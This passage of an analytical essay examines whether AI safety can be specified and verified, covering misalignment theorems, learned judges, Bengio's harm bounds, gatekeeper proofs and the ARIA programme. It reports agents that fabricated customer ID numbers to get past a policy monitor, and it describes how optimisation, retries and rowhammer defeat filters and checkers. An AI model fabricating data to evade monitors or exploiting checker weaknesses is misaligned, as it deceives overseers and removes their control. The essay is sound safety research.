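*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about when this happens. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the machine's goal mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L.

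Suppose a health service spends £1 million a year on preventing bleeding and £1 million on preventing strokes. If a and b are the two budgets in millions, let the benefit be

log₂ a + log₂ b,

so that halving either budget always costs one unit. The even split gives a benefit of 0, which is the best possible for a total of £2 million. A machine whose goal mentions only bleeding will move money away from strokes. It can gain at most one unit, because the bleeding budget can at most double, but every time it halves the stroke budget the service loses another unit. When only £1,000 is left for preventing strokes, the benefit is about −9.

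The theorem assumes the following:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute, and more of any attribute uses up more of a limited resource.
- The machine's goal omits at least one attribute, always rewards more of those it includes, and never changes.
- The machine pushes its goal as high as it can go.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad for the person. The exact condition is that, for every level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, which here means that no attribute can run off to infinity within the set.

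Under these assumptions, the person's utility eventually falls to any level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true no matter which attributes are mentioned.

The amount of damage depends on the assumptions. If a law guarantees at least £500,000 for preventing strokes, the benefit falls only to about −0.4. If the benefit were a + b, moving money would do no damage, and the fourth assumption would be false.

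Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the machine must keep every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, a suitable goal can make each of its gains a gain for the person too. They admit that it is hard to make a machine leave a large and unknown set of things alone. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the goal to cover whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the machine might be wasteful, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

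Small mistakes can matter as much as omissions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a machine should pass through a useful intermediate state on the way to its real goal. If the reward for the intermediate state is even slightly too high, the machine can get more reward on average by staying there forever.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a safe goal must contain. Their answer is at least

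D / p bits.

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a highly capable system could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it tried. D measures how far the required performance exceeds what the system would achieve with an arbitrary goal. The smaller p is, the more alternatives the designer has to specify in case the first safe outcome is unreachable.

Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount of information needed is prohibitive, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes. That estimate seems to assume that the designer must describe each outcome in full. Picking out a safe outcome can take much less information, about 30 bits if one outcome in a billion is safe. With p at one in a billion, a required score of 0.5 and a score of 0.01 for an arbitrary goal, the formula gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. Developers already train language models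 on far more text than that. A much smaller p would make the bound enormous. But the theorem also assumes that nothing about one outcome's value can be inferred from another's, which is implausible for outcomes that differ only in a detail. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they also study groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement could remain just as large.

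Their results concern systems that pursue outcomes with great skill. Simple or random behaviour is safe in their model, and limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount can make an imperfect goal useful. The results do not cover rules that judge actions directly, such as a maximum dose.

If developers train the adviser to maximise a score that counts bleeding but ignores strokes, it may learn to tell everyone to stop taking blood thinners. A specification that only filters out bad answers gives the adviser nothing to maximise. But if developers then train the adviser to get as many answers as possible through the filter, the filter's omissions become dangerous again.

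### Whether a cautious specification needs to be complete

Young argues that every specification of harm is incomplete, and states this in terms of information. Let O be the truth about whether an answer is harmful and S the specification's verdict. The entropy H(O) is the average number of bits needed to settle the truth, and the mutual information I(O; S) is how many of those bits the specification supplies. Young's claim is that

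I(O; S) < H(O)

whenever there is any uncertainty about harm, however much data or computing power the developer has.

Mutual information is at most H(O), and it equals H(O) when the specification settles every case. The claim is therefore that no specification settles every case. Young derives it from the idea that harm is "external" to the specification and from the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about its source. But the two sides of that inequality can be equal, so the strict inequality depends entirely on externality, and Young does not give a full proof. If "external" means that some part of the concept never reaches the specification, the argument is circular. The conclusion may well be true of harm, but the mathematics adds little support.

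Young also proposes I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of how well a system is aligned. It is a poor measure of safety because it treats rejecting a harmless answer and permitting a harmful one as the same kind of error. Suppose there are 100 equally likely answers, 20 of them harmful. A cautious specification that permits 40 harmless answers and rejects the other 60 answers captures only 24% of the information about harm, but it permits no harmful answers. A second specification that permits all 80 harmless answers and one harmful answer captures 89% of the information, even though it is less safe.

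A specification can therefore be good enough for a proof of safety even if it rejects many harmless things, as long as it rejects everything harmful. It is then incomplete in the same way that a sound verifier can be incomplete.

The best reply to the argument from fragile values is that ruling out a few grave outcomes does not require a description of everything people care about. A rule against fatal overdoses, for example, does not need a theory of boredom. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a related point about an AI's goals. It accepts that the worry about fragile values has force, but argues that AI systems do not need long-term goals that people would be happy to see them pursue to extremes.

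Ammann defends limited specifications on similar grounds. Engineers can list the conditions a system must avoid in one setting, which is much easier than describing human preferences as a whole. Other people can inspect an explicit list, and narrow AI tools can search it for gaps. One of her examples is a rule that a new virus must have no protein that would let it enter human cells. Checking this would not require simulating the whole body. She accepts that the rule would also forbid some helpful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells to work.

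An advantage of a rule like this is that it can define the danger in terms of proteins and cells, so nobody has to predict people's decisions. The harm from most advice depends on such decisions, so even a narrow rule against fatal strokes faces Shah's challenge. The alternative is to write rules about the text itself and make them strict enough to cover every likely reaction.

In medicine, such rules also block advice that patients need. Suppose the adviser may never suggest that a patient stop or change a prescribed drug. This blocks the most dangerous answer to the question about the extraction, but it also blocks "skip your next tablet and go to hospital now" when a patient on a blood thinner is vomiting blood. The developer could make an exception for emergencies, but would then have to define one. Allergic reactions, accidental double doses and instructions from the patient's own doctor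 would need exceptions too. Each exception makes the rule longer and creates another way for a harmful answer to pass.

The developer could instead forbid all medical advice and have the adviser refer every patient to a dentist. Suppose 1,000 patients ask late on Sunday about an extraction on Monday, and 200 of them will stop taking the drug unless somebody persuades them not to. If stopping causes a stroke in one patient in 200, there will be one stroke on average. The referral passes any rule that compares it with giving no answer, although a clear warning might have prevented the stroke.

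A less drastic option is to let the adviser use only answers that doctors have approved in advance. To cover five drugs, four kinds of extraction, three ranges of blood-test results and the eight possible combinations of three other conditions, the doctors would have to write 480 answers. A program could easily check that the adviser's text matches the approved answer for the details the patient gave, but not whether those details were right. The doctors would have to write another set for the next question. Patients with a condition not on the list would get no answer, and they may be the ones who most need individual advice.

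## Using a learned model in place of a written definition

Doctors cannot approve an answer to every question in advance, but a language model can assess almost any text. If a reply tells the patient to stop the blood thinner for two weeks, a current model will usually flag the risk of a stroke. It will usually also flag a reply that recommends ibuprofen. The developer could therefore drop the written definition and count an answer as harmless if a model classifies it that way.

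### Barnett's argument and the replies

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued that language models were close to solving this part of the problem. Barnett was disagreeing with Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long described specifying human values as a serious difficulty. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Someone wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the device throws her out of it. A more careful wish might still leave her badly burned, unless it mentioned everything else the person cares about.

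Barnett wanted a function that anyone could query to get roughly the verdict an ordinary person would give on an outcome. A system that understands human values might still not provide this, because it might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4, then a leading model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett concluded that it was probably on the way to providing such a function, at about human quality. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the values it described.

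Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted a superintelligent machine could predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because designers have to get those values into the machine's preferences, and accurate predictions don't do that. Another critic compared Barnett's function to a short program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good. The program is simple, but it solves no part of the problem. Barnett's defenders objected that a stranger on the phone lacks the context of the decision and thinks too slowly, while a built-in language model has neither problem.

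Yudkowsky's objection has less force when the learned model only filters answers from another system, the adviser. The adviser's goals don't need to match the model's judgements, because a separate program discards every answer the model rejects. The filter's reliability then depends on how often the model is wrong, and on whether the adviser tends to give answers that the model misjudges. Barnett's view that it is unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement may be fair for everyday use, but a model that wrongly approves one answer in a thousand is not a sound specification, even if a doctor would make the same mistake as often.

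### What a proof would then establish

Let f be the adviser and J the judge. The property to prove is that, for every question x,

J(x, f(x)) = accept.

The verifier has to analyse f and the judge J together, and both are networks too large for current tools to handle even separately. Even a successful proof would show only that J accepts f's outputs, which would be easy to prove for a judge that accepts everything. BEAVER avoids analysing the networks' parameters and can use a language model as its judge if the verdicts are deterministic, but according to the BEAVER paper, its guarantees are relative to the judge the tester picks.

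The remaining gap is easy to state:

chance of a harmful answer ≤ chance that the judge rejects + chance that the answer is harmful and the judge accepts it.

A proof about the two networks can reduce only the first term on the right. People have to examine answers to estimate the second. Suppose doctors examine 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find none that the judge wrongly accepted. By the rule of three, they can say with 95% confidence that the judge wrongly accepts at most one answer in 1,000. If a proof then shows that the judge rejects fewer than one answer in a billion, the overall limit is still about one in 1,000. This limit applies only to the adviser and the kind of questions the doctors sampled.

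The doctors' own verdicts may also differ. An answer that suits a pianist who fears a stroke may be wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who fears bleeding, but a judge that sees only the text must give both the same verdict. Readers can at least see which patient a written rule favours, whereas a learned judge's choice is somewhere in billions of parameters and may change in the next version of the model.

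### How optimisation finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 possible answers. It scores 999 of them correctly, somewhere between 0 and 1. The last answer is dangerous and should score −10, but the judge gives it 2. A test on 100 random answers would miss this mistake nine times out of ten, but a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer would pick the dangerous one every time. Training the adviser to score well has a similar effect, because it makes the adviser more likely to give answers that the judge overrates.

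Retries alone can also defeat a filter. If a judge catches 99% of harmful answers and the adviser keeps producing new ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), includes a 2025 study in which language models judged plans for physical tasks. Even the best judge missed 10% of the faults, though it raised no false alarms. The survey rates the study as being at high risk of bias, and warns that a model that writes unsafe plans can also justify them when asked to criticise its own work.

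Judges do worse when somebody is trying to fool them. LlamaFirewall, which Meta runs in production, combines a detector for manipulative prompts, a check on the agent's reasoning and a scanner for insecure code. In tests it cut the success rate of attacks on agents by 90%, to 1.75%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would still have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

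Vojta Kovarik, commenting on Barnett's essay, accepted that current models do care about people's preferences, but said the real question was whether this would survive much stronger optimisation. Kovarik would become more optimistic if developers could make models resist manipulative prompts without extra filters. LlamaFirewall is an extra filter, so its results don't meet that test. As Barnett expected, developers now steer commercial models with principles in ordinary language. An early set, for the method called Constitutional AI, had 58 principles. Dantas and colleagues note that two such principles can conflict and that the model cannot prove it has complied with any of them.

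### Translating rules into logic

A language model can also translate written rules into a formal language once, before anything runs. People can then read the translation, and a conventional verifier can use it to do the checking. The most common choice for agents is temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

Suppose the rule is that the adviser must ask about the patient's blood test before it gives advice about the drug. A correct translation is "no advice until a question about the test". A model might instead produce

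always (advice → eventually a question about the test).

This formula is well formed, but it requires every piece of advice to be accompanied or followed by a question. A verifier that applied it correctly would wrongly accept an adviser that gives advice first and asks afterwards, and wrongly reject one that asks, gives advice and stops.

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and regard this step as the main bottleneck. They cite a benchmark on which models translate descriptions of planning tasks into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's translations were well formed 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning, according to a program that compared them with reference translations. The best model with extra training for the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. More than 90% of the leading models' translations into temporal logic are also well formed, but no study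 in the review got errors of meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do much better. In a 2025 study, GPT-5 translated plans and rules into formal models, and a conventional checker then decided whether each plan followed the rules. Its decisions had an F1 score of 96.3%, a measure that counts both false alarms and misses. Nobody checked whether the translations were right, so some correct decisions may have come from faulty translations.

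Asking the user about ambiguous phrases and breaking long rules into short ones both reduce errors, but neither proves that the translation keeps the original meaning. No method could prove this, because the original rule is informal. For the same reason, nobody can prove that seL4's specification matches what its users expect.

Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, skip the translation. Their tool, NLForge, looks for memory errors in C and C++ programs, such as using a block of memory after the program has released it. A language model writes a short description of what each function needs and what it does, for example that a pointer "must not have been previously freed". The tool starts with functions that call no others and works upwards, so the model has descriptions of everything a function calls before it checks that function. This is Floyd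 and Hoare's method of preconditions and postconditions, with a language model in place of the proof checker.

Compared with showing the model the whole program at once, the descriptions improved results on several groups of test programs, especially for smaller models. Other groups remained difficult, and splitting up the work sometimes caused new mistakes. Li and Song could measure this because memory safety has an exact definition and the test programs have known answers, whereas no such set of answers exists for harmful advice.

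### When blocking each unsafe step is not enough

Even a correct rule can fail to produce a good result if it applies to only one step at a time. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues give most weight to a 2026 study of agents that carry out transactions for customers under a written policy. A monitor stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the policy, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked an action, the agents often made up a customer's identification number to get past the check, and when that failed they tried another. Dantas and colleagues call the lost performance the "verifier tax".

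The study used only two fairly small open models, and nobody has repeated it. Dantas and colleagues put its figures in their lowest category of certainty, along with six of the survey's eight other main claims. The tax also seems to depend on what the monitor does after it blocks an action. The Agent-C system steers the model towards a permitted action instead of just refusing the forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

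No method in the survey combines soundness, completeness, the capacity to handle long plans, a faithful link to what people meant, and useful performance.

### Many theories and a cautious bound

A single judge gives one verdict, even when the evidence fits several theories of the world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping many theories and weighting each by the evidence. A theory's weight is proportional to its prior weight (its weight before any data) multiplied by the probability it gives to the data observed so far. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

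Suppose three theories remain about what happens if the patient stops the drug.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of a stroke | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| B | 25% | 1% | 0.0025 |
| C | 5% | 20% | 0.0100 |

The weighted average is about 1.3%, but if C is true, the real risk is about 15 times that. Bengio and colleagues therefore pick the theory with the largest product of weight and harm, here C, and use its 20% as the estimate.

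They prove that with enough data this estimate is never too low. Let w and h be the weight and harm probability of the chosen theory, and w\* and h\* those of the true one. The chosen theory has the largest product, so wh ≥ w\*h\*. As data accumulates, the true theory eventually gains the largest weight and keeps it, so w\* ≥ w. Therefore h ≥ h\*.

The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, that the theories form a possibly infinite list and make different predictions, and that the true theory is on the list and has a prior weight above zero. It doesn't give the amount of data needed.

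An agent's observations depend on its own actions, so they are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from highest to lowest weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories kept. In the example, α = 0.01 keeps all three theories and gives a bound of 20%. Raising α to 0.1 excludes theory C and lowers the bound to 1%, which is below the average.

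The guarantee therefore depends on a small α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. If α is smaller than that product, the true theory always stays in the set, and the bound holds at every step. But in a large collection of theories, each has a tiny prior weight, so α must be tiny too. The set may then include far-fetched theories under which almost any action is harmful.

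The experiment shows this problem on a small scale. An agent chooses up to 25 times among ten options, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden pattern, one of 1,024 possible, determines which features earn a reward. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game, so the options with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. A guardrail blocks any option whose estimated risk of explosion is above a limit. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each setting.

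With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. In between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, α would have to be below about 0.00005, well within the range where the guardrail is too strict to be useful. Even with a guardrail given the hidden pattern, the agent often died when the limit was 10% per choice, because 25 choices at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

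The theorem also assumes that the harmful event is already defined. In the game, that event is a payment above the threshold. Beyond the game, Bengio and colleagues assume that someone has specified harm, perhaps in ordinary language, and that the theories cover the possible interpretations. They leave generating data about harm to future work. For the patient, one interpretation might compare the outcome with no answer, and another with the best available advice. Counting strokes cannot show which comparison people mean. A bound that covers every plausible interpretation would often forbid useful advice, since most answers are worse than the best one.

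Bengio and colleagues discuss a related difficulty with records. One theory might define the event as harm occurring, and another as somebody recording harm. While the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish the two. If the records fail, for example because patients had strokes at home that nobody reported to the developer, the evidence starts to favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the set until the first failure. If the correct theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the system could avoid tampering in the first place.

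The listed open problems include the amount of computation needed to find the weights and the errors of the network that would have to estimate them. An agent might learn to propose actions whose risk that network underestimates. Optimisation exposes the same weakness in any learned judge.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the long-term plan, in which developers would train the system from scratch to approximate the weights on competing theories. They could then use it as a guardrail for any agent, however that agent was built.

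*AI Safety* (2026) describes two features of the design. The first, consequence-invariant training, is meant to ensure that the system, called the Predictor, gains nothing from the effects of its predictions, so it has no incentive to manipulate people. The second is that the training data records that a statement was made without treating it as true. If a company says its product is safe, the Predictor has to work out separately whether it is. A model that only imitates text can confuse what was said with what is true. In principle, this feature addresses a weakness of using ordinary language models as judges, which may repeat what people tend to say about a risk instead of estimating it.

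*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and 15 co-authors, 2026) contains the main theoretical result since then. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a formal safety case for the design. The guarantees concern goals that might arise inside the Predictor, but the paper acknowledges that somebody could still build the Predictor into an agent. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold what it knows but would not lie. A filter would therefore have to treat an uncertain prediction as a reason to reject an answer.

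An honest Predictor would help most with questions of fact. A developer could ask it how likely the patient is to have a stroke within 30 days of reading a given answer, then check its estimates against later cases. But the developer has to choose the question, and one about strokes leaves out bleeding. If the developer asks for the chance of "harm" instead, the estimate depends on which outcomes the Predictor counts as harm.

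## Checking each output instead of proving the network safe

A developer who cannot prove anything useful about a large network can check its outputs instead. In the gatekeeper design, an untrusted AI system must submit a proof with every output, and a small trusted program, the gatekeeper, lets the output through only if the proof is valid. Unlike a filter with a learned judge, the gatekeeper makes no mistakes for the AI to find, as long as the checker works and the proof is about the right property.

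### How a gatekeeper works

Suppose an AI system controls the heater in a water tank that must never get hotter than 50 degrees. The engineers write a specification requiring the water to stay at or below 50 degrees for the next three hours. They also write a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. In their model, the heater adds however many degrees the AI chooses, spread evenly over each hour, and the tank loses 1 to 4 degrees an hour to its surroundings. The thermometer reads 30 and is accurate to within one degree, so the water starts at 31 degrees or less.

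The AI proposes to add 8, 8 and 6 degrees, and submits the upper limits 31, 38, 45 and 50 as its proof. The gatekeeper checks that 31 + 8 − 1 = 38, that 38 + 8 − 1 = 45 and that 45 + 6 − 1 = 50. No limit is above 50, so the gatekeeper passes the plan to the heater. If the AI had proposed 8, 8 and 8, the last limit would have been 52 and the gatekeeper would have rejected the plan. The AI could then try again, and the heater would stay off in the meantime.

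The check doesn't use the AI's parameters, so the gatekeeper would do the same three sums even if the network had a trillion parameters or its outputs were aimed at overheating the tank. An AI that is bad at finding proofs may leave the water too cold, but it won't overheat it.

Tegmark and Omohundro build their plan for safe AI on this division of labour. They start from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification. An AI may write the program and the proof, but not the checker, which can be very small. They cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language that covers mainstream mathematics. This checker is 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

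They would build the check into drones, laboratory machines and the processors that run AI, so that none would accept an instruction without a valid proof. People would remain responsible for the specifications, and AI would help them spot omissions.

### Three components and their grades

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general version of the plan. Its 17 authors include Bengio, Tegmark, Omohundro and Ammann. They define a "guaranteed safe" system as one with a world model, a specification and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. They include the world model so that the verifier can prove something about the consequences of the system's outputs. Without it, a verifier can prove only how the outputs depend on the inputs, as in the proofs about aircraft networks.

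Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: models of causes and effects that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
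| Specification (0–7) | 2: a rule in ordinary language that an AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to state | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

At level 5, the highest for world models, no world model is needed because the proof holds in every possible world. At level 10 for verifiers, people can also read and follow the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, where the developer at least knows how much of the testing remains.

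A high grade in one component does not make up for a low grade in another. BEAVER's bounds for a prompt would reach level 9 as a verifier, but BEAVER has no world model, so the bounds don't cover what happens after somebody reads the response. Asking a language model whether an answer is harmful gives a specification at level 2.

The design works best when the world model is much simpler than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are far simpler than any program that plays it well. Similarly, the axioms of geometry are easier to write down than a program that proves theorems from them well. They accept that whether this holds in other fields is an empirical question. It is doubtful that it holds for medical advice, because the world model would have to cover how patients' bodies respond and what patients do after reading the answer.

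### Objections to proofs about the world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, objects that a proof applies to symbols and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's onboard design was free of certain errors for every permitted input, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so most of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

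The same is true of the water tank. The proof assumes that the tank loses at least one degree an hour, and on a very hot day it might not. Dalrymple and colleagues deal with this by including the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001 per hour, that is 97.6% for a day but only 37% for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Someone also has to supply ε, because no proof can, and if ε is an estimate, the final figure is also an estimate.

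Ammann replies that Dickson offers a false choice between complete certainty and no guarantee. A proof can set a limit on a probability, or cover only a short period. In the tank, switching off the heater always cools the water if the model is right. A simple backup controller can take over at any time, so the gatekeeper needs to check only that the next hour's heating keeps the water at or below 50 degrees. Engineers already have a design like this, the black-box simplex architecture, in which the proof covers the system's ability to recover rather than everything the main controller might do.

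A runtime monitor adds further protection by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. After the first hour of the approved plan, the water should be at 38 degrees or less, so the thermometer should read no more than 39. If it reads 42, something is wrong with the model or the equipment, and the monitor switches to the backup. This works if the heater still responds, but not if it no longer switches off.

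Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but notes that developers wouldn't need it if they really had a guarantee. He is right about a true guarantee, but a proof and a monitor together can still be safer than either alone. Monitoring also requires some warning before the harm occurs, such as a tank heating up over hours. A patient who has stopped taking a blood thinner may notice nothing until the stroke.

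Dickson also objects that the most serious threats are too complex to model and that nobody has the data to run such models. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells. As for the data, a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

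These figures matter only if the specification depends on such detail. As Ammann points out, a model can be useful without being precise. For example, we can know that the tank will stay below 50 degrees without tracking its water molecules.

Ammann's example of a table-tennis robot is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained the robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber on the bat, and the robot went on to win matches against human players. This is evidence that simple models can be useful, but a proof needs a sound model, and the simulation had no proved limit on its error, as Ammann acknowledges.

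Dickson also asks how anyone can tell that a proof applies to the machine they are using. A proof about a circuit design does not cover a circuit with a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot see which model is answering. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a certificate to a particular system, but agrees that this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

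Hatfield-Dodds complains more broadly that advocates use closed, well-understood systems to show that the approach is feasible, but argue for its importance by citing the dangers of powerful AI in general, which often involve language and people. He adds that these arguments often come from different people, and Ammann herself does not propose the approach for chatbots.

However, Dalrymple and colleagues' list of applications includes an agent that diagnoses diseases and gives medical advice. Its specification is to diagnose precisely and offer "precise and effective treatment recommendations", and its world model covers the human body and relevant factors in the environment. Neither is close to something a program could check. The example restates the aim without showing how to reach it, which supports Hatfield-Dodds's complaint.

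### DNA synthesis: predicting harm or enforcing a list

DNA synthesis machines build DNA to order. Researchers use them to develop vaccines and drugs, but somebody could also use one to make a dangerous virus. Both main proposals use these machines as an example, and the example shows how much depends on the choice of specification.

In the most ambitious version, the gatekeeper must establish that a sequence is harmless. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an AI that would not produce biological designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an agent that verifies that a given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. Its world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease.

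Dickson's objections apply fully to this version. A sequence can do harm in several ways. For example, it might encode a new virus, or somebody might insert it directly into the DNA of human cells. Ammann's narrower rule, which looks for proteins that would let a virus enter a cell, does not require simulating the body, but it covers only some of these harms.

Omohundro later said that he and Tegmark meant a system in which a biosafety board draws up a list of approved sequences and the gatekeeper makes sure that the machine produces nothing else. The system would not work out for itself which sequences are safe. The specification is then that the sequence is on the list, which a program can check letter by letter without any model of the human body. The remaining task is to prove that nobody can get the machine to skip the check.

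A list of forbidden sequences would be less restrictive, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. But a machine that relied on a forbidden list would accept a new pathogen that wasn't on the list. If it checked only for exact matches, it would also accept a listed sequence with one letter changed. A machine that accepts only approved sequences would reject both.

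However, this check also rejects almost everything else. There are about 10^60 possible sequences of just 100 letters, so the list can contain only a tiny share of them, and a team developing a new vaccine would have to wait for the board's approval. The board must also consider what somebody could assemble from approved pieces. If it approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it, even though every proof about the machine is still correct. People decide in advance what is harmful, as the doctors do when they approve a fixed set of answers for the AI adviser.

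### When the hardware breaks the model

Even a check against a list runs on a physical computer. Suppose that one memory cell records whether a sequence is approved, and that engineers have proved from the circuit diagram that only the checker can change it. The proof contains no error, but it describes ideal transistors, so an attacker could still change the real cell with a technique called rowhammer. The attacker rapidly rewrites the cells on either side, which disturbs the middle cell electrically until its value flips, although no instruction has written to it.

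Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this example in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer no. They think a proof that a superintelligent AI will behave well is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the world works. Even if such a proof were possible, they doubt it would be worthwhile, and they approve of justified risks. They oppose building such an AI because they expect disaster as the normal outcome, and they compare building it to driving a car toward a cliff rather than driving one with faulty seatbelts.

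Dalrymple and colleagues, who advocate proofs, acknowledge that hackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware, and they want specifications to cover those properties. Tegmark and Omohundro, who also advocate proofs, propose sensors that detect tampering and circuits that then erase their secret keys. Engineers can model a physical effect such as rowhammer only after someone has discovered it, and Tegmark and Omohundro list detecting every physically possible attack as a problem for future research.

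A known and limited attacker is therefore much easier to defend against than an AI that understands the hardware better than the people who designed it. HACMS showed that a proof can rule out whole classes of attack by a limited attacker. Against such an AI, the proof's value depends on whether its list of physical effects is complete.

### ARIA changes its plans

The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme that Dalrymple designed. It has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. When it began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

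The programme had planned to pay a dedicated team to train AI systems to write the models and proofs. ARIA cancelled this part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

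Ammann had taken over as programme director by May 2026, when she set out a new plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, she explains that the £18 million intended for training AI went to tools instead, including languages for writing world models and software that lets many AI agents work on proofs in parallel. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

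She gives several reasons for that choice. AI is making attackers more capable, so the need is urgent. HACMS had already shown that verified software can withstand professional attackers. The work of proving a system safe grows quickly with the system's size, which was the main obstacle, but AI can now do much of that work. Dalrymple had added that results come faster in information technology than in physical industries. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that used to have their own wires now run over the internet.

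Cybersecurity also suits the method because much of the description it needs already exists. A firewall's code describes exactly what the firewall does, including its bugs. Engineers still have to state separately what it should do, but a rule such as "discard any message without valid credentials" is easy to write formally. However, the shift to cybersecurity is also a retreat from the original aim. The 2024 plan was to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers, whereas a verified firewall protects a power grid from AI systems that may have no gatekeeper.

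The new plan also leaves questions about specifications open. Ammann says a specification might, for example, set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Doing nothing may be a sensible baseline for an automatic controller on a power grid, but for a doctor it has the flaw that Beckers and colleagues identified, since a doctor who treats nobody would always meet the limit. The programme funds research on how people affected by a system can agree on acceptable risks. It also funds research on Dickson's last objection, which was about how an outsider can tell that a proof belongs to a particular system.

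Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to examine those most carefully. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

### Proofs from machines that nobody has to trust

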